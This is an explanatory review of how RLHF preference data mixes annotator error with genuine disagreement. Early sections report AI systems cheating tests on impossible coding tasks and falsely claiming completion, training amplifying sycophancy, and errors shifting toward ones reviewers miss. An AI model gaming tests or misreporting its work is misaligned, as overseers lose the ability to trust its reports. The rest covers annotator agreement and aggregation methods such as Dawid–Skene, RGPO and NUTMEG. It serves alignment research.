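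Random errors can be informative for the same reason. A respondent who always picks the better reply reveals which one is better but not by how much. Someone who errs more often when the replies are close also reveals something about the size of the gap. Chan and colleagues tested eight types of irrationality in small random decision problems and found that all but one could be more informative than perfect rationality, given enough data and the right degree of irrationality. But they chose their simulated people's rewards and biases themselves, so they always had a correct model of those people, whereas developers have no such model of their respondents.

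### How training amplifies the errors

A reward model can be accurate on average and still do harm once an AI system trains against it. Suppose 1 reply in 100 contains a confident falsehood, and the reward model scores those replies above all others because respondents found them convincing. If the system writes one reply, it shows the user a falsehood 1% of the time. If it writes 16 and shows the highest-scoring one, the rate rises to 15%, and with 100 replies it rises to 63%. The reward model is equally accurate in each case, but a larger set of replies is more likely to include a falsehood, which then gets the highest score.

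Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring replies more probable. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this training makes a system more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised version, training multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that rises exponentially with the reply's score. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average factor is larger for replies that agree with the user than for replies that correct them.

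With light training, whether the system becomes more sycophantic depends on whether replies that agree with the user score higher on average. With heavier training, a few replies with extremely high scores can outweigh the average. A reward model that prefers corrections on average could therefore still make a heavily trained system more sycophantic if its highest scores go to flattery. A developer who checks only the averages would miss this. The effect is small if the system almost never agreed with the user's false belief before training, because there is little for training to amplify.

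The bias can come from respondents. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes earlier research in which people comparing replies were more likely to prefer those that matched a user's views. Shapira and colleagues then tested several models, datasets and ways of introducing a bias. Reward models often favoured agreement. Optimisation changed behaviour in every configuration they tried, and this preference predicted the direction of the change.

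Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent sycophancy from increasing. But a developer can penalize an error only after identifying it and finding a way to detect it, so errors that nobody has noticed stay in the reward.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training shifts a system's mistakes toward those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs contain an error, and reviewers spot 15 of them. If training eliminates those 15 outputs, 5 of the remaining 85 are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 20% to about 6%, but reviewers who once caught three-quarters of the errors now catch none. They could easily take the lack of visible errors as proof that the system is reliable.

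In many fields, later experience exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that do safety research, where a missed error could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

They also cite developers' own measurements of recent models on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't show that human feedback caused the behaviour, since developers also train coding models on automatic tests. Any claim of success was also easy to recognise as false because the tasks were impossible, whereas wrong answers about values are rarely easy to recognise.

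## Disagreement that remains after careful thought

Some people would still disagree about which reply is better even if a developer corrected every mistake in their answers. Researchers usually start by measuring how often two people give the same answer, but both errors and differences in values affect this rate.

### How often respondents agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing the same two summaries picked the same one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. The researchers running the project agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the disagreement did not come only from careless hired workers. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers and the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient labellers and the easiest comparisons.

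The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reports that the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. That figure could be low even if the crowdworkers often agreed with one another.

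In later studies, agreement varies more with the question asked than with the year. *HREF* (2024) compared each of four annotators with the others and found 67.0% agreement on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across types of task. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed 70% of the time about which reply was more helpful and 86% about which was more harmless. People who compared AI-written arguments for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed only 56% of the time about which was more persuasive.

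Some papers report a corrected figure called kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. If both options are chosen equally often, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.45, and the 56% agreement on persuasive arguments to 0.12.

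Two papers from June 2026 show how much agreement depends on the task. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, three people compared 400 pairs of replies for carers of people with dementia, and their κ was 0.52. It rose to 0.78 on one set of easier comparisons. For *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, three people judged 100 pairs under a protocol that fixed the criteria. Their κ was 0.71, and all three gave the same label to 70 of the pairs.

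None of these rates measures how much of the disagreement would remain after careful thought. Two people who want the same thing but each click the wrong reply 16% of the time will agree 73% of the time.

### Why people disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of human comparisons. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of replies, and four people judged each pair. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored the replies in each. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if people disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

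Small error rates can make people disagree on a large share of pairs. If four people all want the same thing and each slips 10% of the time, they will fail to be unanimous on 34% of pairs. It is more informative to count only the pairs where some people strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other, because slips are a less likely explanation for those. They made up 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's.

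The researchers then sorted diverging pairs by what seemed to divide people. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column covers whether a better question would help.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Would a better question remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request has several sensible meanings | 20% | 22% | Yes, if it states what the user meant |
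| Length | 38% | 44% | Partly, if it states how much detail the user needs |
| Layout | 20% | 32% | Partly, if it states how the user will read the reply |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Often, if it states what the user already knows |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% | No |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% | No, but checking the facts might |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% | Only where the risk is unclear |
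| Claims that the AI can't do the task | 4% | 4% | Partly, if it states what the AI can do |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% | Only where the user's purpose is unclear |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% | Rarely |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and cite the work as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of these cases. The evidence is weaker than these claims suggest, because the "mistakes" in the table are the AI's, which some respondents noticed and others missed or forgave. The table has no category for people who misread a reply or clicked carelessly. The researchers inferred the causes by examining the pairs, and a visible difference in length doesn't prove that length decided anyone's answer. They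 also agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for each pair (κ just under 0.6).

Still, the categories show that respondents often answer different questions. One user in HelpSteer2 asked the AI to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply, the AI described itself as a robust, scalable server, while in the other it showed a prompt for typing commands. People who disagreed about these replies may just have guessed differently about what the user wanted.

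People can also disagree because the question they are asked is unclear. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared one overall judgement with separate judgements about helpfulness and safety. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall judgement, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Splitting the question therefore reduced disagreement by between an eighth and a fifth. But somebody still had to make a value judgement later about how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

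Splitting a question doesn't help if people understand its words differently, as in the example from Ghafouri and colleagues where respondents disagree about what "helpful" means. A developer who trains a separate model for each group preserves a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction could have removed. Asking people how they understood the word would help identify these cases.

Respondents may also disagree because they hold different factual beliefs. Two respondents may both want a correct answer, for example, but only one of them knows that a reply recommends the wrong algorithm. Explaining the mistake might lead them to agree, but rewording the comparison won't supply the missing knowledge.

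Tastes and moral weights are harder to change. Someone can know everything relevant about two parody recipes and still prefer the sillier one. A MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply rejected the idea and the other offered suggestions. Respondents may disagree about what harms animals, which is partly factual, or about how much an animal's suffering counts.

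Such conflicts were much more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. A developer who studies mainly prompts about recipes and databases will see disagreements about length and layout, and may wrongly conclude that people's moral views hardly differ.

### Differences between groups and within them

If people differ mainly by country or age, a developer could learn a separate standard for each group. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* gives limited support for that plan. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The dataset includes samples matched to the UK and US censuses by age, gender and ethnicity, but all participants used English.

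People's backgrounds had some influence on what they chose to discuss. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the associations tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people from the US asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But people from different backgrounds also asked the same questions and scored the replies differently. One cluster of conversations about whether God exists included seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

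The ranking of models also changed with location. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven among those in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret because random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. The evidence of disagreement within a single country is clearer. The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown beside three others, compared with 25% if all four were equally popular.

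People did agree on some general aims. Participants rated the importance of AI replies being factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their scores for whether an AI should reflect their own values averaged 54 and spread widely across the scale.

Meta's Community Alignment project gives a better comparison between countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose one of four replies to each. Most sets of replies ranged either from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, or from economic and physical security to self-expression. Both dimensions come from the World Values Survey, a long-running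 study of people's values.

The researchers gave each choice a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which end of the dimension it favoured, and averaged each person's scores. The distributions were similar in all five countries, with most people near the middle and many clearly on one side or the other. The two dimensions did not explain differences between countries, although they do in the World Values Survey. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that this is because their requests were everyday and non-political, while the World Values Survey asks about matters such as God, abortion and national pride.

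The spread within countries is probably smaller than it looks. The main analysis excludes one of the four replies, a language model's default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time. If the questions were divided evenly between the two dimensions, that leaves roughly three choices per American on each. Someone who picked at random from the other three replies would have about a 74% chance of averaging at most one-third or at least two-thirds, and so of appearing to have a definite leaning.

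Leaving out the default may also hide a difference between countries, since Indian respondents chose it only 35% of the time. That could reflect different values, or different reactions to the default's wording and style. The survey therefore supports the claim that country is a poor guide to a person's choices on everyday requests, but it doesn't give a precise ratio of variation within countries to variation between them.

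The survey also shows how agreement can depend on which replies people choose from. Suppose a grieving user would welcome a reference to their faith, but all four replies are secular. A religious respondent and a secular one may agree on the kindest of the four, though they would have disagreed if a religious reply had been available. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of the 2,582 prompts, so researchers can examine how opinions differ on the same prompt.

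Other studies find group differences of varying size. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. In the PRISM data, *HumT DumT* found no significant association between a preference for human-like replies and a person's race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

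Evidence is mixed on whether disagreements about offence and harm follow demographic lines. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of polarisation, while the effect of age varied between datasets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that people agreed little about the safety of AI conversations, but their demographics predicted their ratings only weakly. People agreed more about politeness, although demographic effects there were strong. Low agreement therefore does not show that the disagreement is between demographic groups.

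Failing to find a difference between groups is also only weak evidence that there isn't one. Participants in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) preferred replies edited to reduce risks 66.8% of the time, and the study found no significant overall effect of location, language or experience. Yet it estimated that people whose first language was South Asian were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the edited reply, a difference large enough to matter if it were real.

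### What information and discussion change

First answers can't show which disagreements would persist, so some researchers have let people hear other views and then asked them again.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test in which computer science researchers reviewed the cases where their scores for long AI-written answers differed most from an AI model's scores. They reread the text, along with the model's reasoning where available, and could keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer about equally often whether the question was in their specialism or only near it. Outside their specialism, they switched more often and called the difference subjective less often. Missing knowledge probably explains some of the switching, although people may also defer to a confident explanation they can't check.

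In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers who disagreed about how to classify a text exchange reasons, after which they could change their answers. One task had an objective answer and the other was subjective. Discussion resolved some disagreements but not others, depending on how divided the workers were at first, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they argued. This fits the causes above, since a worker can point out a word that another missed, but that won't settle a disagreement about where the boundary of a category lies.

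Moral questions need a separate test, and Navajas and colleagues (2019) ran one in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*. They recruited live audiences in two countries, with 3,288 people in the first study and 582 in the second. Participants privately judged how acceptable a controversial action was in several scenarios. They then discussed their views in groups of three and tried to agree on a rating.

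The groups that agreed on a rating often combined people with extreme but uncertain views and one person with a moderate view and high confidence. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues interpret this as mediation rather than simple conformity or persuasion by a better argument. Confidence doesn't make a moderate view correct, so the same process could pull a group away from a well-founded extreme position.

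A group's agreed rating can also make its members' disagreement look smaller than it is. Suppose three people rate an action 2, 5 and 9 out of 10, then agree on 5 as a group. If they privately answer 3, 5 and 8 afterwards, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings has fallen only from 7 points to 5, so most of the original disagreement remains.

Deliberative polls reduce the pressure to settle on one answer. The organisers recruit a broadly representative sample, provide balanced briefing material, and arrange moderated discussions and sessions with experts. Participants answer confidential questionnaires before and after, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll in which more than 500 registered US voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Compared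 with a control group, their opinions changed substantially, in ways that brought Democrats and Republicans closer together.

The private questionnaires make open conformity a less likely explanation, and the control group makes it unlikely that outside events caused the change. But the participants received information, met their opponents and heard arguments at the same time, so we can't tell from the result which of these mattered most. Their views moved closer together but did not become unanimous. Many policy disagreements depend on predictions about costs and effects, and people can revise those predictions without changing what they value.

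AI systems can also help people find common ground. Xu, Santosh and Plank describe work by Tessler and colleagues (2024) in which a language model combined people's written views on divisive political issues into group statements. Agreeing on a statement is useful when people need to make a joint decision, but they may accept the same words for different reasons.

### Would ideal reflection bring agreement?

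Participants in these experiments had far from unlimited time and perfect information, so the remaining disagreement has two possible interpretations. One is that people have not yet reflected fully. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that claims about what we have reason to do presuppose that fully rational people would converge in their desires about what to do. On this view, if two people still disagree about an action, at least one of them has missed a fact or an argument, or has reasoned badly.

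Some AI training makes a similar assumption. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an approach that treats respondents' answers as evidence, as though each person were reporting on something independent of their own opinion. It cites Anthropic's 2022 assistant as an example because the assistant's designers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Under this approach, varied respondents are valuable because they notice different things, and a developer would expect their answers to converge given good evidence.

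The opposing view is that careful people can keep different values without making any mistake. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people will continue to disagree under free institutions because the evidence is complex, they weigh considerations differently, and their different experiences affect how they interpret them. Xu, Santosh and Plank take a related position on training data, distinguishing errors such as misclicks from legitimate variation, which they say developers cannot and should not eliminate.

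In deliberation experiments, people often move closer after discussion, which shows that less disagreement persists than their first answers suggest. But some of this convergence is compromise, and people can agree more about policy without changing their basic values. Disagreement that remains after a weekend of discussion may not be permanent. This makes the view that people would eventually converge hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the participants needed more time.

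Careful thought is most likely to bring people to agreement when they disagree about facts or apply a shared principle inconsistently. It is less likely to do so for tastes, since two people can reason well and still like different poems. It is less clear whether people would come to agree about conflicts between values such as honesty and kindness, because two people might accept all the same facts and care about both values, yet weigh them differently.

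Neither view accounts well for the possibility that people's conclusions depend on the order in which they consider the arguments. If they do, two people who start with the same values could reflect carefully and still disagree. Researchers could test for this by giving similar people the same arguments in different orders, with the same time to reflect, and comparing their final answers.

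## Telling error from disagreement in the data

If two people want the same thing but each picks the wrong reply by accident 20% of the time, they will agree on only 68% of comparisons. One person who makes mistakes at that rate will also repeat only 68% of their own answers when asked again. A developer who sees 68% agreement between people therefore has no evidence yet that they disagree about values.

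The same figure can also hide a lot of disagreement. If people slip only 10% of the time, two people with the same preference will agree 82% of the time. Two people with opposite preferences will agree 18% of the time, whenever exactly one of them slips. If d is the share of comparisons on which their preferences really differ, then:

agreement = 0.82 × (1 − d) + 0.18 × d = 0.82 − 0.64d

Setting this equal to 0.68 gives d = 0.22. So 68% agreement fits people who never differ and slip 20% of the time, or people who differ on 22% of comparisons and slip 10% of the time.

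A majority can also reflect either real disagreement or careless answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give an example in which 60% of answers favour one AI model's replies over another's. Attentive people who really divide 60 to 40 would produce this result. So would people who all prefer the same model but answer attentively only 20% of the time, since half of their careless answers would favour it by chance. Cai and Li use prior knowledge to choose between these explanations, for instance that true majorities in such comparisons rarely exceed 70%.

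Some researchers estimate error directly from agreement. *When Annotators Disagree*, a paper about training on noisy labels, treats agreement scores as directly related to the error rate and uses them to adjust the learning algorithm. This is reasonable when every question has one right answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends first deciding how subjective a task is, and treating disagreement as noise only if it comes from mistakes or unclear methods. But the same two replies can differ both in the drug dose they give, which one may get wrong, and in their bedside manner, which people may judge differently.

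### Comparing people with themselves

To separate slips from disagreement, a developer needs to know how often people slip. Retest agreement provides an estimate, by the formula given earlier for one person's repeated answers. Combining the two formulas gives:

d = (retest agreement − agreement between people) / (2 × retest agreement − 1)

If people match their own earlier answers 82% of the time but match each other 68% of the time, then d, the rate at which two people's underlying preferences differ, is 0.14 / 0.64, or 22%. If they also match their own earlier answers only 68% of the time, d is zero.

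Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a more general version, in which each person has their own probability of choosing A. They also prove that no analysis of anonymous, forced choices can replace the repeats. In their starkest case, answers split evenly between A and B for one of three reasons:

| Reason for the even split | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
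|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating questions helps identify lasting disagreement, and a "no preference" option identifies choices people would otherwise make only because they had to pick. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data that followed their model, which checks the mathematics but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

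The formula for d assumes that slips are independent, meaning that one slip doesn't make another more likely, either by the same person or by someone else. It also assumes that everyone slips at the same rate, whether or not they disagree on the question.

The second of these conditions fails when people remember their earlier answers. Suppose people never truly disagree and make errors 20% of the time, but on a quarter of the repeats they remember their first answer and give it again. Retest agreement rises from 68% to 76%, and the formula gives a disagreement rate of 15% when the true rate is zero.

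Differences in care have a similar effect. If half the respondents slip 5% of the time and the other half 35%, average retest agreement is 72.5%, but two people picked at random agree 68% of the time. The formula then gives d = 10%, although everyone wants the same thing. Developers can check for this by looking at the careful respondents separately. They would match each other about 90% of the time, as often as they match their own earlier answers.

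Both rates must also come from the same people and the same questions. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while participants in the three-day retest repeated their own answers 68% of the time. Under the formula's assumptions, people can't, on average, agree with others more than with themselves, so these two figures only show that the tasks differed.

When people make the same mistake on every retest, the formula can't identify it as an error. It counts the mistake as persistent disagreement if only some people make it, and misses it entirely if everyone does.

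### Removing slips from a set of answers

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeated answers to correct the data behind AI classifiers, which sort content into categories. They wanted to recover each person's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they saw the same item many times without remembering it. This answer is stable, but the person may not have thought carefully about it.

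Their main example was a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Between four and ten people judged whether each comment was toxic, and the data included about 100,000 repeated judgements. Few comments had enough repeats to analyse alone, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how divided the answers were. Among comments that 55% to 60% of people called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate of 17.6%.

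The next step removes the slips from the split. With two possible answers:

settled share = (observed share − slip rate) / (1 − 2 × slip rate)

If six out of ten people call a comment toxic, the settled share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 65%. The correction strengthens the majority a little, but about a third of people still hold the opposite view. (The paper's own worked example gives 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% unsettled, which doesn't follow from its published equation.)

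Gordon and colleagues then asked how well the best possible classifier could do, meaning one that always gives the majority's answer. Under the usual test, which treats the majority as correct, it scores perfectly. Against individual people's settled answers, it would flag the comments behind only 49% of the "toxic" answers, and 23% of the settled answers about the comments it flagged would be "not toxic". For four other tasks, they calculated how many individual answers match the majority, before and after the correction:

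| Task | Raw answers | After removing estimated slips | Basis for the slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% | Predictions from other people's answers |
| Ratings of adult content | 79.1% | 79.5% | Repeated answers |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% | Predictions from other people's answers |
| Objects in a photograph | 90.1% | 91.1% | Predictions from other people's answers |

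Slips explain almost none of the disagreement about adult content. They seem to explain more of it for news articles, but that dataset had no repeated answers, so Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict each person's answers from those of people who answered similarly, and counted its wrong predictions as slips. This method can be far off. On the adult content, it gave an average slip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from actual repeats. They acknowledge that it also works poorly for a lone dissenter, whose stable view is hard to predict because it fits no group.

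They checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same Jigsaw comment at least three times, treating the person's most frequent answer as their settled one. Starting from one answer per person, the correction closed about a quarter of the gap between the accuracy measured with raw answers and the accuracy measured with settled answers.

The correction works better for large minorities than for small ones. When the estimated slip rate exceeds the share of people who dissent, the method sets that share to zero. If one person in ten dissents and the estimated slip rate is above 10%, the method therefore records no dissent, even if that person would give the same answer every time.

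### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Most preference data contain no repeated answers. Developers who want to know which respondents to trust can instead compare each person with everyone else, using a method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It needs to know only who gave which answer, and it works as follows:

1. Guess the true answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate how often each person gives each answer when the truth is A and when it is B.
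3. Use these rates to work out how probable each possible true answer is, giving more weight to people who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For example, suppose two people choose A and one chooses B. The first two have been right 60% of the time, the third has been right 90% of the time, and A and B are equally common as true answers. If A is true, the probability of these three answers is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If B is true, it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. B is four times as likely, so the algorithm gives it a probability of 80%, even though most people chose A. In the next round, the algorithm recalculates everyone's accuracy, counting this question as 80% B and 20% A.

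Keeping separate rates for each true answer lets the algorithm correct for habits as well as carelessness. If someone calls nearly everything a tie, for instance, their ties carry little weight. Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable under the model as before, so the algorithm settles on a solution, though it may not be the best one.

The algorithm rates people as accurate when they agree with others it has already rated as accurate, without checking anything against a known fact. This works well if everyone is trying to report the same truth and their errors are independent.

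### Training a language model on the results

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to preference data. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), builds on techniques such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

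RGPO first runs the algorithm with three possible true answers for each pair: A is better, B is better, or they tie. It drops the pairs classified as ties, then weights each remaining pair according to how strongly the reliable respondents agree. If the respondents are equally reliable, a pair that splits them three to two gets a little under 60% of the weight of a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which Zhang and colleagues had searched for causes of disagreement. They trained two small language models using three techniques, each with and without RGPO, and measured how often the models' replies beat those of older GPT-4 models on standard benchmarks. RGPO improved results in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with DPO, RGPO raised the win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%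 on one benchmark and from 35.6% to 38.3% on another that corrects for reply length.

RGPO's largest gain left the model with a lower win rate than it had before any of this training. On HelpSteer2, the model started at 36.9%. Training with one technique lowered this to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it to 26.1%.

It is also unclear how much of RGPO's benefit comes from estimating which respondents are reliable. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, so it trains on fewer, less contested pairs. Removing the pairs that respondents had said they were least confident about produced about half of RGPO's gain on the first benchmark, but much less on the second. The gain vanished when Huang and colleagues left out the reliability estimates, but those estimates also determine which pairs count as ties.

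The updated release of HelpSteer2 includes individual scores, as Xu, Santosh and Plank note, but doesn't identify who gave them. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of scores as one person. They found that scoring patterns differed between positions, but a position's "reliability" may reflect several people's answers.

RGPO assumes that every comparison has a "latent true preference". Huang and colleagues say that this is a statistical device for combining conflicting answers, and that they don't mean to force a single objectively correct one. But the method still assigns one verdict to each pair and scores people by how well they match it. Win rates against another model don't measure whether the resulting system serves dissenting respondents any worse.

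### When a minority looks unreliable

Suppose ten respondents answer the same 100 questions without making any mistakes. They all agree on 70 questions. On the other 30, three of them disagree with the other seven, and would still disagree after long reflection.

Dawid–Skene starts from the majority vote, so it treats the seven as correct on all 100 questions. It then calculates that the seven are 100% accurate and the three are 70% accurate, although nobody made a mistake. Those rates make the majority's answers look even more certain in the next round, and the algorithm stops with the same rates.

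The algorithm also applies the three dissenters' low score to unrelated questions. Suppose it now rates each of them at 70% and each of the seven at 99%. On a new question, the three choose B and one of the seven chooses A. The probability of these answers is 0.99 × 0.3³ = 0.027 if A is true, and 0.01 × 0.7³ = 0.003 if B is true. The algorithm therefore gives A a probability of 89%, favoring one person's answer over three people's because the three disagreed with the majority about something else.

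A retest would reveal the problem, because all ten people would repeat every answer even though two people picked at random would agree on only 86% of the questions. The original answers also contain evidence of it. If each of the three dissenters had slipped 30% of the time, independently of the others, all three would have dissented together on only about 3 questions out of 100, but they did so on 30. Dawid–Skene can't use this evidence because it assumes that people's errors are independent once the true answer is known.

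Methods that screen for attention can also mistake disagreement for error. Cai and Li propose showing users two replies, one from a stronger AI model and one from a weaker model, and keeping the answers of users who tend to prefer the stronger model's reply. In most of their analysis, they assume that all users who pay attention would prefer that reply equally often. A user who carefully chooses the weaker model's reply for its plainer style would look like someone who clicks at random.

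### Allowing more than one true answer

A natural fix is to let each group of people have its own true answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this with a model that assumes people in the same group share one view of each item and report it when they are paying attention. When they aren't, the model assumes they answer from personal habit, such as always choosing the first option.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew everyone's true opinion. The simulation had 150 respondents, 20% of them in a minority group, and five people labelled each of 500 items. As the two groups differed on more items, Dawid–Skene and four other standard methods recovered fewer of the minority's views but stayed accurate about the majority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' views. Its estimates of how careful each person was correlated at 0.81 with the true values,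 compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar of the older methods.

The minority's results were still less accurate, mainly because it gave fewer answers. With five randomly chosen people per item, about a third of items receive no answer from a group that makes up 20% of respondents. In a separate test, five answers per item were enough to reach 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of respondents. For a group that made up 10%, even 15 answers per item were too few to match that.

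NUTMEG also needs each person's group as an input. Developers often use demographic categories, but these may predict little about people's answers. If the three dissenters above were an older man, a younger woman and a recent immigrant, each would be alone in their demographic group, and the model would again treat their answers as carelessness. Developers can instead form groups from the answers, by looking for people who dissent together. Ivey and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

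Even when two groups are easy to tell apart, showing that they want different things takes care. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of replies. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups preferred opposite replies on 9.2% of these pairs.

Slips alone could produce a figure like that. If all four people wanted the same thing and each slipped 18% of the time when choosing between two replies, the two pairs would contradict each other on about 9% of the comparisons where each pair was unanimous. A stronger test would be to regroup the same answers so that each pair contained one crowdworker and one expert. If the regrouped pairs contradicted each other just as often, the difference between experts and crowdworkers would not explain the contradictions.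 Jha also found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items, which makes it hard to treat either pool as holding one shared view.

A more basic limit is that group models can't use preferences alone to tell a shared factual error from a difference in values, because both can produce the same answers. Suppose the three dissenters all learned the same false claim about a drug, and the 30 questions are about that drug. A model with two groups would treat each question as having two true answers, even though one group's answers rest on a factual error. Questions about the drug with known answers could reveal the false belief.

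### Testing for different readings

Groups can also form because people understood the question differently. If 60 out of 100 respondents take "helpful" to mean informative and choose reply A, and the other 40 take it to mean comforting and choose reply B, all of them may give the same answer on a retest, but two people picked at random will agree only about 52% of the time. The formula then gives a disagreement rate of about 48%, even if clearer instructions would have led all 100 to choose the same reply.

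The simplest way to test whether ambiguous wording caused a 60 to 40 split is to give randomly chosen respondents a version of the question that spells out one meaning. If the split disappears, the original wording caused it. If it remains, the ambiguity wasn't the reason. Asking respondents which meaning they had in mind takes less work, but they may invent an interpretation afterwards to justify a choice they made for another reason.

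Annotators can also help separate mistakes from valid disagreement by explaining their labels and then evaluating the explanations. Ivey and colleagues describe earlier work by Weber-Genzel and others that used this method for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations are harder to evaluate on value questions, where an evaluator may reject one only because they don't share the values behind it.

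Clarifying a question can also hide a disagreement. Someone may read "helpful" as "comforting" because they think comfort matters more in that situation, and agreement on a narrower question would not settle whether it does.

### Are individual differences stable?

All these methods depend on people differing in consistent ways. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested this with two datasets in which the same four people labelled every item and explained each label. In one of them, a natural language inference dataset, they trained a classifier on 250 items to recognise which of the four had written an annotation, and tested it on 250 others. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

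The classifier was right about 57% of the time when given a single label and explanation, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50 annotations by the same person. Individual answers mostly reflected the item, but each person's habits became clear over many items. The second dataset, in which people judged how closely two sentences matched in meaning, showed the same pattern more strongly.

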